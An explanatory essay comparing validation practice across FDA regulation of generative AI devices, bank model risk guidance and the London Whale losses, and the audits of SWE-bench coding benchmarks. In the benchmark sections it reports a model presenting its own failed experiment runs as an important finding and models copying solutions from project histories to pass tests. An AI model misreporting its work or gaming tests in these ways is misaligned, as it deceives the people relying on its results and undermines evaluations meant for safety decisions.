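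The FDA is considering an approach modelled on how doctors qualify. A device would first be benchmarked on its medical knowledge and safety, then undergo "clinical confirmation", for example by running silently alongside normal care. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the FDA would evaluate the finished device as patients or clinicians use it, not the foundation model alone.

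The FDA is mostly asking for advice about changes that suppliers make to their models. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, lists a question about how device makers should detect and evaluate these changes. It also describes a voluntary file in which a supplier could give the FDA confidential information about its model. The file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and device makers would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness themselves, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). Information about the current model also would not show how a later version behaves.

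Lenz (2026), a device regulation specialist, argues in *Regulating a Moving Target* that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names. Lenz's more serious objection is that the FDA does not discuss how a company should write the requirements that determine its acceptance criteria. Existing quality rules also call for retesting after a design change, but a generative device may drift without any design change that its maker can identify.

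The proposed benchmarks are meant to be reusable, so they have the same problem as the 500 X-rays. Here the test questions also pass through the supplier's computers, so the device maker depends on the supplier to keep them out of later training data.

A company could still set an acceptance criterion for one important failure, such as requiring that the software tell fewer than one in 1,000 patients with urgent symptoms to wait. By the calculation used for the tablet camera, showing this with 95% confidence would require testing 2,995 messages from such patients without an error. If the supplier changed its model every month and the company tested each version on new messages, the company would need about 36,000 messages a year, all labelled by clinicians.

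## Banks: independent model validation from 2011 to 2026

A bank's trading desk knows at the end of each day, at no extra cost, how much it has gained or lost, so bank regulators could ask for regular comparisons of a model's forecasts with what later happened. Hospitals find such comparisons difficult, and the maker of a generative medical device would have to pay clinicians to label its test messages.

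Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, to price securities and to estimate how much they could lose. In April 2011 two US regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), set out how banks should validate these models. Bankers call the guidance SR 11-7, the number of the Federal Reserve letter that accompanied it. Less than a year later, JPMorgan Chase approved a faulty model that contributed to a loss of at least $6.2 billion. In April 2026 the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with looser guidance, SR 26-2.

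### The 2011 scheme

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) says that a model can do harm if it contains errors, or if it is sound but used for something it was not built to do. Validation has to cover both, and the regulators divided it into three parts.

The first is *conceptual soundness*. A reviewer examines the model's theory, assumptions, variables and data, and asks whether they make sense for the intended use. Suppose a bank builds a model of mortgage defaults from ten years in which house prices only rose. The model may fit those years very well and also do well on held-out loans from the same period. A reviewer could still reject it without running any tests, by asking what it would predict if prices fell.

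The second part, *ongoing monitoring*, begins when the bank starts using the model. Staff check that the incoming data are still accurate and that nobody has changed the code without approval. They also track how often users override the model, because frequent overrides suggest that it needs revision.

The third part, *outcomes analysis*, compares forecasts with real results. Its best-known form is back-testing, which uses data from a period not used to develop the model. The regulators treat scores on held-out samples as a useful part of development but no substitute for back-testing. By their standard, the test-set evaluation that most machine learning projects rely on happens before validation.

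All three parts depend on what the regulators call *effective challenge*, meaning criticism from objective, informed people who can get a model changed. These critics need a reason to look for faults, so they should generally have no role in building or using the model and no stake in the verdict. They also need enough technical knowledge to find the faults and enough standing in the bank to make others act on them. One sign of that standing is a record of models that the bank has changed after a review. The regulators were wary of relying on a model's users for criticism, since users are less likely to question a result that benefits them.

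This differs from a pass mark, which fixes in advance which results are acceptable. If the tablet camera misses one of 299 cracked tablets under a zero-failure plan, it fails, no matter who reads the result. Banks also set limits beforehand, and the Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), refers to "predetermined thresholds of acceptability". But a reviewer can still reject a model that meets every threshold if its reasoning is unsound. The drawback is that the chance of a bad model getting through depends on the reviewer, so nobody can calculate it the way they can for the camera.

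In banking, benchmarking means comparing a model's estimates with those of another model or data source, whereas a machine learning benchmark ranks models on shared tasks. A large difference between the estimates calls for an investigation, which may find that the other model is wrong. The regulators warned that close agreement can also be falsely reassuring.

### Counting the bad days

Banks most often back-test *value-at-risk* (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a fixed period at a stated level of confidence. If a bank's one-day VaR is $10 million at the 99% level, it should lose more than $10 million on only one trading day in a hundred. Each day with a larger loss counts as an exception.

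A year has about 250 trading days, so a correct model should have 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 exceptions on average. If the days are independent, the probability of exactly *k* exceptions is

P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k)

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. For zero to four exceptions, the probabilities are 8.1%, 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%, which add up to 89.2%. A correct model will therefore have five or more exceptions in about 11% of such years.

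If a bank rejected every model with five or more exceptions in a year, it would have about a 68% chance of rejecting a correct one within ten years. The test can also miss a bad model. If losses exceed the limit on 2% of days, twice as often as they should, the model will still have four or fewer exceptions in about 44% of years.

More data would help. If a bank counted exceptions over four years, or 1,000 trading days, and investigated any model with 15 or more, it would wrongly suspect a correct model about 8% of the time and overlook the bad one about 10% of the time. But few trading portfolios stay the same for four years, and the bank will probably have revised the model by then.

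For these reasons, an exception calls for inquiry but does not prove a fault. Bad days also tend to cluster when markets are turbulent, so the assumption of independence is often wrong, and the regulators asked banks to check for such clusters. Exceptions can still raise a bank's capital requirement, because international rules multiply its VaR by a factor that rises once there are five exceptions in 250 days. *JP Morgan's VAR multiplier increases following Q2 breach*, a report in the trade publication Risk.net, describes a quarter in which the bank's largest loss was 122% bigger than its model's estimate. The multiplier rose to 3.85, so the bank had to hold more capital against the same estimated risk.

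Back-testing works for daily trading because it produces 250 results a year, while a model of annual losses produces only one. If the model's limit is meant to hold in 99 years out of 100, the bank would wait a century on average for the first loss above the limit. For models with long horizons, the regulators recommended early-warning measures, such as tracking performance soon after the model's introduction, but did not consider them a replacement for back-testing.

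The bank also has to be able to see the outcome. If it turns down an applicant because of a credit model's prediction, it never learns whether that person would have repaid the loan. Similarly, if doctors act on a sepsis alert and the patient doesn't develop sepsis, the hospital can't easily tell whether the treatment prevented it or the alert was wrong.

### JPMorgan's new model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office managed about $350 billion in deposits that the bank had not lent out. One of its portfolios held credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The office's London traders took positions so large that the press called them the "London Whale" trades.

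JPMorgan Chase announced the findings of its own task force in January 2013, the same week it agreed to consent orders with the Federal Reserve and the OCC. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) in March, drawing on the task force's report, nearly 90,000 documents and more than 200 recorded calls and message exchanges.

The office's old VaR model worked at the 95% level, meaning that it estimated the loss the portfolio would exceed on 5% of days. According to an OCC examiner, it averaged the losses on the worst 33 of the previous 264 trading days. That is a sensible shortcut because, if gains and losses follow a bell curve, the average loss on the worst eighth of days is almost exactly the loss exceeded on 5% of days.

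In 2011 the bank told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, a measure that determines how much capital a bank must hold. The direct way to do this is to sell risky positions. In December Javier Martin-Artajo, the manager who oversaw the traders, proposed a reduction of $13 billion, of which $7 billion would come from changing the models. The plan included a new VaR model, which Martin-Artajo assigned to Patrick Hagan, an analyst in the same office who had never designed one before. Hagan later told the subcommittee that he had felt "rushed" to finish it.

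The traders had a reasonable argument for replacing the old model. At the 95% level the bank expected 12 or 13 exceptions a year, and according to Hagan there had been none in the previous year. If the old model had been correct and the days independent, the chance of this would have been

0.95^250 ≈ 0.0000027, or about one in 370,000.

The days were probably not independent, and a calm market after a rough one could produce the same result. The result was still good evidence that the old model had overstated the risk, but it was not evidence that the new model was right or that the figure should fall by half.

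On 16 January 2012 new trades pushed the office over its VaR limit of $95 million and the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. The bank stayed over its limit for four days, then raised the limit to $140 million until the end of the month, by which time it expected the new model to be in use. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer each approved the increase by email, writing only "I approve." Martin-Artajo meanwhile urged Hagan to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation".

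The bank approved the new model on 30 January and applied it to the figures for 27 January. The office's VaR for that day fell from $132 million to $66 million, although its positions were the same.

### What the reviewers found and approved

The reviewers belonged to the Model Review Group, part of the bank's risk division and separate from the traders. They found mathematical and operational problems. For example, staff calculated VaR by hand in spreadsheets, a process the group called "error prone". The group asked the office to automate the process and fix the other faults, but approved the model before the office had done so. Nobody set deadlines for the fixes, and the office never completed them.

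Bank staff told the subcommittee that they normally ran a new model alongside the old one for several months. The task force found that the reviewers had not compared the two models' results. They had done only limited back-testing because the office lacked the data for more.

Hagan also had to run the finished model, which often meant entering trading data for hours a day. Dolfing (2024), a project consultant's account of the failure, quotes the bank's description of staff "copying and pasting data from one spreadsheet to another". One formula mistakenly divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. For a rise from 1.9% to 2.1%, it would give 5% (0.2 / 4.0) instead of the correct 10% (0.2 / 2.0).

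The task force thought this error had probably halved the volatility in the model's calculations. Because VaR rises and falls with volatility, the error could explain much of the drop from $132 million to $66 million. The model also contained a component that the reviewers had never tested or approved. Hagan did not notice the faulty results until April or May.

Someone had recommended lowering the office's VaR limit from $95 million to $70 million when the new model took effect, but the bank left it unchanged. Because the new model produced lower VaR figures, the same limit allowed the office to take more risk. The portfolio's net size grew from about $51 billion at the end of 2011 to more than $157 billion by the end of March 2012, without the office's VaR exceeding the limit again. On 6 April the new model put the office's VaR at $68 million, while the old one would have put it at $192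 million.

The bank went back to the old model in May. It lost at least $6.2 billion on the portfolio in 2012 and, according to Dolfing, paid $1.02 billion in penalties the following year.

### Was independent validation enough?

The Model Review Group was independent on the organisation chart. It identified the spreadsheet problem before anyone used the model, but it did not stop the bank from using the model. The task force found some evidence that pressure from the office had sped up the review and made the group more willing to overlook operational flaws.

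The bank had not followed SR 11-7, which was nine months old by then. The guidance told banks not to use a model with significant deficiencies until they had fixed them, except under very tight constraints. It also advised testing a revised model and its predecessor against the same real outcomes, and warned that spreadsheets were particularly prone to error. The bank's failure to follow the guidance is only a partial defense of it, because after any failure one can say that the challenge was not effective. When the bank released the model, its records showed a completed review by a separate group.

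Simple rules from the other professions would have helped. A drug maker would have treated the manual spreadsheets as an open deviation, which blocks the next stage unless a written assessment clears it. The task force concluded that the reviewers had no basis for expecting the automation on time. A machine learning engineer would probably have run both models on the same past year, if the data were available, and asked why one estimated half as much risk as the other. Quality professionals would also recognise the wish for a model that gives the desired answer, because it resembles testing into compliance.

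More back-testing might not have been enough either. The portfolio lost money on each of the last nine trading days of January, more than $75 million in total, but the average daily loss was just over $8 million, far below the VaR from either model. A test that counts only large daily losses could easily have shown no problem. Back-testing also depends on accurate records of gains and losses, and according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the traders were misstating the value of their positions to hide losses.

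Another model did show the growing risk. The *comprehensive risk measure* estimated how much the portfolio could lose over a year in a badly stressed market. The estimate rose from just under $2 billion on 4 January to $6.3 billion for 22 February, although technical problems delayed the later figure until March. The office's chief market risk officer, Peter Weiland, told Martin-Artajo that the new numbers looked like "garbage". C.S. Venkatakrishnan, who ran the bank's model risk group, investigated and explained that the increase came from $33 billion of new positions, not from any change to the model. This was competent, independent criticism, but the traders disputed it and then made some of their worst trades in the second half of March.

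Hagan had a serious statistical objection to this measure, which depended on estimating events with a probability of about one in a thousand. He called it "madness" to hope that the model was valid so far beyond ordinary experience, and nobody could have back-tested such a figure in a working lifetime. The figure was also close to the eventual loss of $6.2 billion partly by coincidence, because the portfolio kept growing after February and the market was fairly calm. But a threefold increase in seven weeks was a good reason to examine the positions, even for someone who distrusted the exact number. Venkatakrishnan's explanation could be checked against the trading records in a day or two.

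Validation could still have helped in this case. An OCC official told the subcommittee that a slower review would have forced the traders to reduce their risk. That is plausible, though the bank had already shown that it was willing to raise a limit instead. Its risk managers were also in a weak position. Weiland described the job as reporting risks to the people in charge, without challenging their trades.

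The OCC, which was entirely independent of the bank, had received copies of emails about the new model in January but asked no questions at the time. In November 2012, after the losses, it judged the bank's management of its VaR models "unsafe and unsound".

### What changed in April 2026

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, was issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It keeps the three parts of validation and the idea of effective challenge, but it relaxes much of the rest:

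| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Guidance on what banks "should" do to meet supervisors' expectations | Not enforceable; failure to comply brings no supervisory criticism |
| Main audience | All banks, in proportion to their use of models | Banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Reviewers | Generally no role in development or use, and no stake in the result | "Sufficient independence"; rigour matters more than organisational structure |
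| Review of each model | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Use before validation | If validation is not feasible, for example for lack of data | Also for "an urgent business need" |
| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

Regulators can still act against violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor model management. The OCC made this kind of finding against JPMorgan, but only after the bank had lost the money. An examiner who sees a weak review before any loss now has less to cite in objecting to it.

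In the OCC bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies cite supervisory experience, industry comments and advances in modelling over the past several years. They want each bank to match its effort to its own risks. This aim is fair because a small bank with a few simple models gains little from a full validation every year. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that the old guidance did not require annual validation.

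JPMorgan's experience gives some support to the clause on organisational structure, because a separate review group did not prevent the failure. The change is also smaller than it may appear. The 2011 guidance already described independence as a way to align incentives and "not an end in itself", and the new version still calls for reviewers with enough standing to get models changed. However, rigour is harder to check than reporting lines. An examiner can see from an organisation chart whether a reviewer reports to the head of trading, but has to go through the model itself to judge how rigorous the review was.

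The clause on urgent business need is harder to defend. In January 2012 JPMorgan's traders could have claimed one, since the bank was over its VaR limit and a new model would solve the problem. SR 26-2 does recommend safeguards in such cases, including telling the people affected about the model's limitations, restricting its use and monitoring it more closely. JPMorgan's managers instead raised the limit and then left it too high for the new model. A bank that allows early use could at least set an expiry date, so that the model stops running automatically if its repairs aren't finished by then.

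The new definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic in spreadsheets. JPMorgan's VaR model would still count as a model because it rested on statistical theory, even though its worst known error was in simple arithmetic. The warning about spreadsheets and the request for strict change control over a model's code have also been removed.

### The exclusion of generative and agentic AI

SR 26-2 covers traditional statistical models and other kinds of AI, but not generative AI or agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). The agencies say in a footnote that they excluded these models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Each bank is left to decide on suitable controls through its own risk management and governance. The draft European rules for drug makers also exclude language models, but that exclusion would keep them out of critical applications, while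 American banks remain free to use them.

One objection to this reason is that SR 26-2 itself treats risk as increasing with a model's complexity and the number of critical assumptions behind it, so a new and fast-changing kind of model should get more attention. The exclusion also removes some uses that the old guidance probably covered. SR 11-7 counted a system as a model if it produced a number, even when all its inputs were qualitative. A language model that reads a loan application and gives the borrower a score from 1 to 10 would fit that description. SR 26-2 excludes that language model but covers an older machine learning model doing the same job.

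The agencies can reasonably answer that their methods do not yet suit these systems. A bank that wants to back-test the language model's loan scores may have to wait several years to see which borrowers default, and by then the supplier will probably have replaced the model several times. A reviewer would also struggle to assess the model's conceptual soundness without knowing what data it was trained on or why it gives a particular score. Detailed rules written in 2026 might have required banks to run tests that soon proved worthless.

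Still, parts of the existing scheme would apply easily to language models. A bank can document the language model's purpose, have someone outside the lending team review the model, and run it alongside the current scoring method before relying on it. The bank can also fix the model version in its contract and repeat the review when the version changes. These steps don't require a settled theory of how language models work, and SR 26-2 could have recommended them without making them compulsory.

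In April the agencies said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on how banks manage model risk, particularly from generative and agentic AI. The request would collect opinions and evidence, and any new guidance would have to come later. Under SR 26-2, a bank that uses a language model in lending decisions has no agreed description of what a sufficient review includes.

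## Coding benchmarks: the rise and withdrawal of SWE-bench

A bank that uses a language model to score loans may wait years to find out how well the model works, but if it wants a model to write software, it can look up a score today. From August 2024, developers of the most advanced models usually quoted their results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults selected by OpenAI. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting these results and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but it withdrew that recommendation in July.

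### From a repaired fault to a test item

The original SWE-bench came out in 2023. It draws on GitHub, a website where programmers develop software together. People report faults in a program there in posts called issues. Programmers then propose repairs, called pull requests, which often include tests of the new behaviour.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how this record becomes a test item. Each item comes from an issue that programmers had already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the repair, and must write a change that fixes the fault.

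Software then applies the model's change and runs two groups of tests that are hidden from the model. One group fails on the old code and passes once the fault is fixed. The other group passes before and after the human repair, so a failure there means the model has broken something else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

This method takes little work because nobody has to write questions or mark answers, and the faults are ones that real users wanted fixed. But the people who wrote the tests already knew what the fix looked like. Some of their tests accepted only one of several correct fixes, and some issues were too vague to show which fix the tests required. Other tests failed only because of the installed version of Python.

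In 2024 OpenAI worked with software engineers to remove such items. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. "Verified" refers to this check of the test items, not to any model.

### A test without a matching requirement

By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. It picked 138 problems that o3, one of its older models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. The reviewers found material flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

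One of these comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code. Pylint includes a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure. A user complained that the tool ignored type hints, the notes programmers write to state what kind of value a variable holds. For a text variable named `a`, the user wanted the diagram to show something like `a : String`. The model is given no other requirement.

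The programmers who fixed the bug wrote a new function named `get_annotation`, and their test file starts by importing it by name. Suppose a model writes code that reads the type hints correctly and draws the right diagram, but names its function `read_type_hint`. Python can't find `get_annotation`, so it stops with an import error. None of the tests in that file runs, and the model fails the item even though no test has checked its diagram.

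In quality terms, this is a test without a matching requirement. Quality teams commonly keep a table that links each requirement to its tests, and the function name would have stood out there because no requirement mentions it. The benchmark's makers could have told the model which name to use, or replaced the test with one that draws the diagram and looks for `a : String`. Pylint's programmers had done nothing wrong, because they wrote the test to check their own repair, which contained `get_annotation`. The test became unfair only when the benchmark's makers used it to judge other repairs.

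An item from SymPy, a mathematics library, has a different mismatch between its description and its tests. A user reported that a function for solving *xⁿ = a* (mod *p*) misses the root *x* = 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*. For example, 0 solves *x⁵* = 289 (mod 17), because 289 is 17 × 17, but the function does not return it. The programmers fixed this fault and two others in one pull request. Their tests cover all three faults, but the model receives a description of only the first. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the first fault correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

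Of the 82 flawed problems, 49 had tests that were too narrow, like pylint's. Another 26 had tests that went beyond the task description, like SymPy's, and seven had other faults.

The figure of 59.4% applies to the 138 problems that o3 struggled with, not to all 500. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the other problems but none of these would score 83.6%. The best score was already 80.9%, which left little room for improvement.

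The audit was also much better at finding strict tests than lenient ones. A strict test makes models fail, so it tends to turn up among the problems that o3 could not solve. But a problem whose lenient test let o3's wrong repairs pass every time never entered the audit. The true share of flawed problems is therefore probably higher than 16.4%.

### Answers in the training data

OpenAI first suspected another problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. One comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The task's tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a detail from the project's release notes, that Django had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1.

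This is *contamination*, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark, about as much as the best score had gained in six months. Some of the answers may have been lucky guesses, so the 6.2 points are not a measure of contamination, but remembering only 31 answers could produce a gain of that size.

A programmer who knew Django well might also have remembered `edit_only`, and nobody would call that cheating. But a company that uses a model for programming mostly wants it to fix bugs that nobody has fixed yet, and the release notes don't help with those.

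To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the reference solution and 15 turns to draw out details. Other models judged how much each reply revealed and whether GPT-5 had given away too much. Each of the three questioned models reproduced the reference solution or exact task details for some tasks, but OpenAI did not say how many.

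Some of the published examples are more convincing than others. Gemini 3 Flash received only the identifier of a Django task and returned both the faulty rule for checking user names and the corrected one. That is hard to explain unless the repair was in its training data. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment and four lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word. But those lines were in Astropy's public code until the human repair deleted them, so the model could have learned them without training on the repair.

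The draft European rules for drug makers would require a company to prevent developers from accessing test data. OpenAI could not have done that with SWE-bench, because the repairs were public before the benchmark existed. OpenAI suggests that makers of new benchmarks protect their files with passwords and that developers filter out files containing a "canary string", a unique piece of text that marks test material. These measures would help with newly written tasks, but they would not remove the original repair from a project's public history.

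### The successor fails its own audit

SWE-bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks than SWE-bench Verified, but they too were generated automatically from the history of software projects. When OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February, it had tested the benchmark for contamination and found fewer and milder cases than in SWE-bench Verified, but it had not yet audited the tasks as closely.

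OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit that followed. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then ran each flagged task's tests and inspected its code, and a researcher made the final judgement. In a separate review, five engineers examined each of the same tasks. OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and retracted its recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the retraction to 8 July, the week OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 Sol model, and names the data company Scale AI as the benchmark's developer.

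| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Audit published | February 2026 | July 2026 |
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed closely | 138 | 286 |
| Engineers per task | At least 6 | 5 |
| Tasks found flawed | 82 | 200 (agents), 249 (engineers) |
| Share of the whole set | 16% | 27% (agents), 34% (engineers) |
| Best score | 80.9% | 80.3% |

SWE-bench Pro therefore seems to have had a larger share of flawed tasks than the benchmark it replaced. Part of the difference is that the July audit also looked for lenient tests. The engineers considered these the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Even without counting those tasks, roughly 23% to 25% of SWE-bench Pro was flawed.

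Many of the flaws were familiar. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that asks for a single space where the hidden test expects two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

Models could still pass some of the tasks that the engineers judged broken. The best score, 80.3%, represents about 587 passes, but the engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so at least 105 of the passes must have come from broken ones. Lenient tests can explain about 69 of those. In the other 36 or more, the model passed even though the tests were too strict or the description was incomplete or misleading. It may have guessed what the tests required or remembered the solution, or the engineers may have judged some tasks too harshly.

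Copying is another possible explanation. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had dropped SWE-bench Pro from its index of coding agents in mid-June. According to The Decoder, the company had found that some models copied the correct solution from the project's record of past changes.

When Artificial Analysis replaced it with a different test, OpenAI's coding tool Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code, which scored 73 running Opus 4.8. This counts against one defence of public test sets, that models keep their order even when all the scores are somewhat inflated, although the new test may also measure slightly different skills.

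OpenAI calls its checking procedure a "quality assurance pipeline". Quality professionals would approve of the procedure but object to the timing. A drug laboratory has to show that a test method works before it uses the results to release a batch, but developers had been reporting SWE-bench Pro scores for months before this audit.

### What a score is supposed to measure

Even with every test repaired, the score would measure only how well a model fixes faults in certain software projects, but people take it as a measure of general programming ability. This is a problem of *construct validity*, the degree to which a test score measures the quality people take it to measure. The idea comes from psychology, which studies traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly.

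*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from mathematics. AIME, a school competition that some benchmarks reuse, does not allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on AIME is therefore poor evidence of how it handles large numbers.

For that study, 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, all from papers at leading conferences up to 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for instance, has no agreed meaning. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

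These percentages depend partly on the reviewers' judgement. When a second reviewer assessed 46 of the papers, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is only moderate, but the 16% figure would have to be far too low for most benchmark papers to be reporting their uncertainty.

The missing calculation is short. For a score of 80.9% on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, the standard error is

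√(0.809 × 0.191 / 500) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points.

The 95% confidence interval for the 80.9% score runs from about 77.5% to 84.3%, so a lead of one or two points between models could easily be due to chance. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% is less likely to be due to chance. If the two results are independent, the rise is 2.3 times the standard error of the difference, which is about 2.6 points.

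This calculation accounts only for chance in which problems were included in the benchmark. The result would be the same if the whole rise came from memorized solutions. Error bars would have improved most of the 445 benchmarks, but they would not have shown whether any of them measured the right thing.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that people care whether a model can do mathematics, not how it scores on one mathematics benchmark. Many imperfect benchmarks together can give a better estimate of such an ability than a single one because their errors tend to average out, but only if those errors are unrelated. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro both take their tests from fixes that programmers had already made, so averaging the two scores would not remove the errors that come from this method.

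### Two models at the top of an index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index. In November 2026, the top two models on the index were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested both and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

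*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), an account of an earlier round, explains the grading. Each task has a list of things Epoch would expect from an employee's work, and the score is the share of the list that the model's work satisfies. Epoch could hand the task over only if the score were 100%. That threshold is an acceptance criterion for a stated intended use, which a SWE-bench score does not have.

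Work can earn a high partial score and still be useless. In the earlier round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set the limit on their output too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An employee who did this would have to repeat the experiment, even if the rest of the report read well.

This kind of grading takes more work than most benchmarks, and Epoch's tasks come from a single employer. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law, but rated it poor at software engineering.

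A single index number can hide such differences. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee split Epoch's index by subject for the previous generation of models. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, but trailed it in software engineering, by 164 to 167. The two had tied at 65% on Epoch's own tasks. A company that chooses a model by its place on the index could pick the weaker one for its work. It would learn more from even a small test on tasks that its staff do every week.

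### Open to correction, and used for safety

A good defence of benchmarks is that they cost little to run and most are public, so anyone can repeat a result or look for mistakes. An outsider can open the pylint test file and see the line that imports `get_annotation`, but outsiders could not inspect JPMorgan's spreadsheets. OpenAI published the flaws in a benchmark it had helped to create, and retracted its advice about the next benchmark within five months.

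This openness also lets tasks and solutions end up in training data. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately, such as those in its GDPval benchmark, where trained reviewers grade the answers. Private tasks are less likely to leak, but outsiders can't check them for errors like the one in the pylint item.

A benchmark's low running cost is also misleading, because finding the flaws took a great deal of skilled labour. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, six reviewed each of 138 and five reviewed each of 286, making at least 7,355 individual reviews. The first 5,097 reviews still left at least 82 flawed problems in SWE-bench Verified. AI agents now make such checks cheaper, and in July they found most of what the engineers found.

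Researchers who compare training methods can tolerate this pattern of use, discovery and correction. A flawed benchmark may waste some of their time, but they can switch to a better one. Flaws matter more when a benchmark informs safety decisions. OpenAI says that tracking and forecasting progress in autonomous software engineering is an important part of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide what safeguards its models need.

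For a safety decision, a score that is too low is often more dangerous than one that is too high, which is the error that costs a customer money. Overly strict tests lower scores, so they can hide dangerous abilities. If a lab had promised stronger safeguards for any model that reached 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a model that could solve every sound problem but none of the 82 flawed ones would score 83.6% and not trigger the safeguards.

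Forecasts can go wrong in the same way. The best score on SWE-bench Pro more than tripled in eight months, but an analyst who saw the best score on SWE-bench Verified rise by only six points in six months might have concluded that coding ability was levelling off. Contamination and lenient tests push scores up, but nobody can count on them to offset the errors that push scores down, because the sizes of all these errors are unknown and change with every new model.

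Neither audit identifies a safety decision that the flawed scores changed. OpenAI had also dropped both benchmarks by November 2026, when it judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). But SWE-bench Verified had been in use for 18 months before the February audit.

Some ordinary quality rules would have helped much earlier. Matching every test to a requirement would have exposed the pylint item in 2024, and matching every requirement to a test would have exposed many of the lenient tests in SWE-bench Pro. A lab would still have to decide which programming tasks would make a model dangerous if it could do them, and how many of them it must complete before the safeguards change, because a list of old software faults can't settle either question.

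## Capabilities that no requirement listed

Quality assurance professionals validate a system by testing it against a list of requirements. This works for a vaccine refrigerator, which has few functions besides keeping things cold. A general-purpose language model will attempt almost any task that someone can describe in words, and no list covers them all. The model can pass every test its developers wrote and still have a dangerous ability that they never thought to test for.

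In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) states that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to do this and attributes the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. In July Anthropic reported that the same model had found a serious weakness in a proposed security standard.

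### The dispute over sudden abilities

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether new abilities appear without warning. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. One example is three-digit addition. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) scored close to zero, while versions with 13 billion or more scored much higher.

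Another example was a test of word meanings on which even the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design or training method was to blame. Google's PaLM, a model of broadly similar design with 540 billion parameters, later scored well above chance, so GPT-3's failure had been weak evidence about what a larger model could do.

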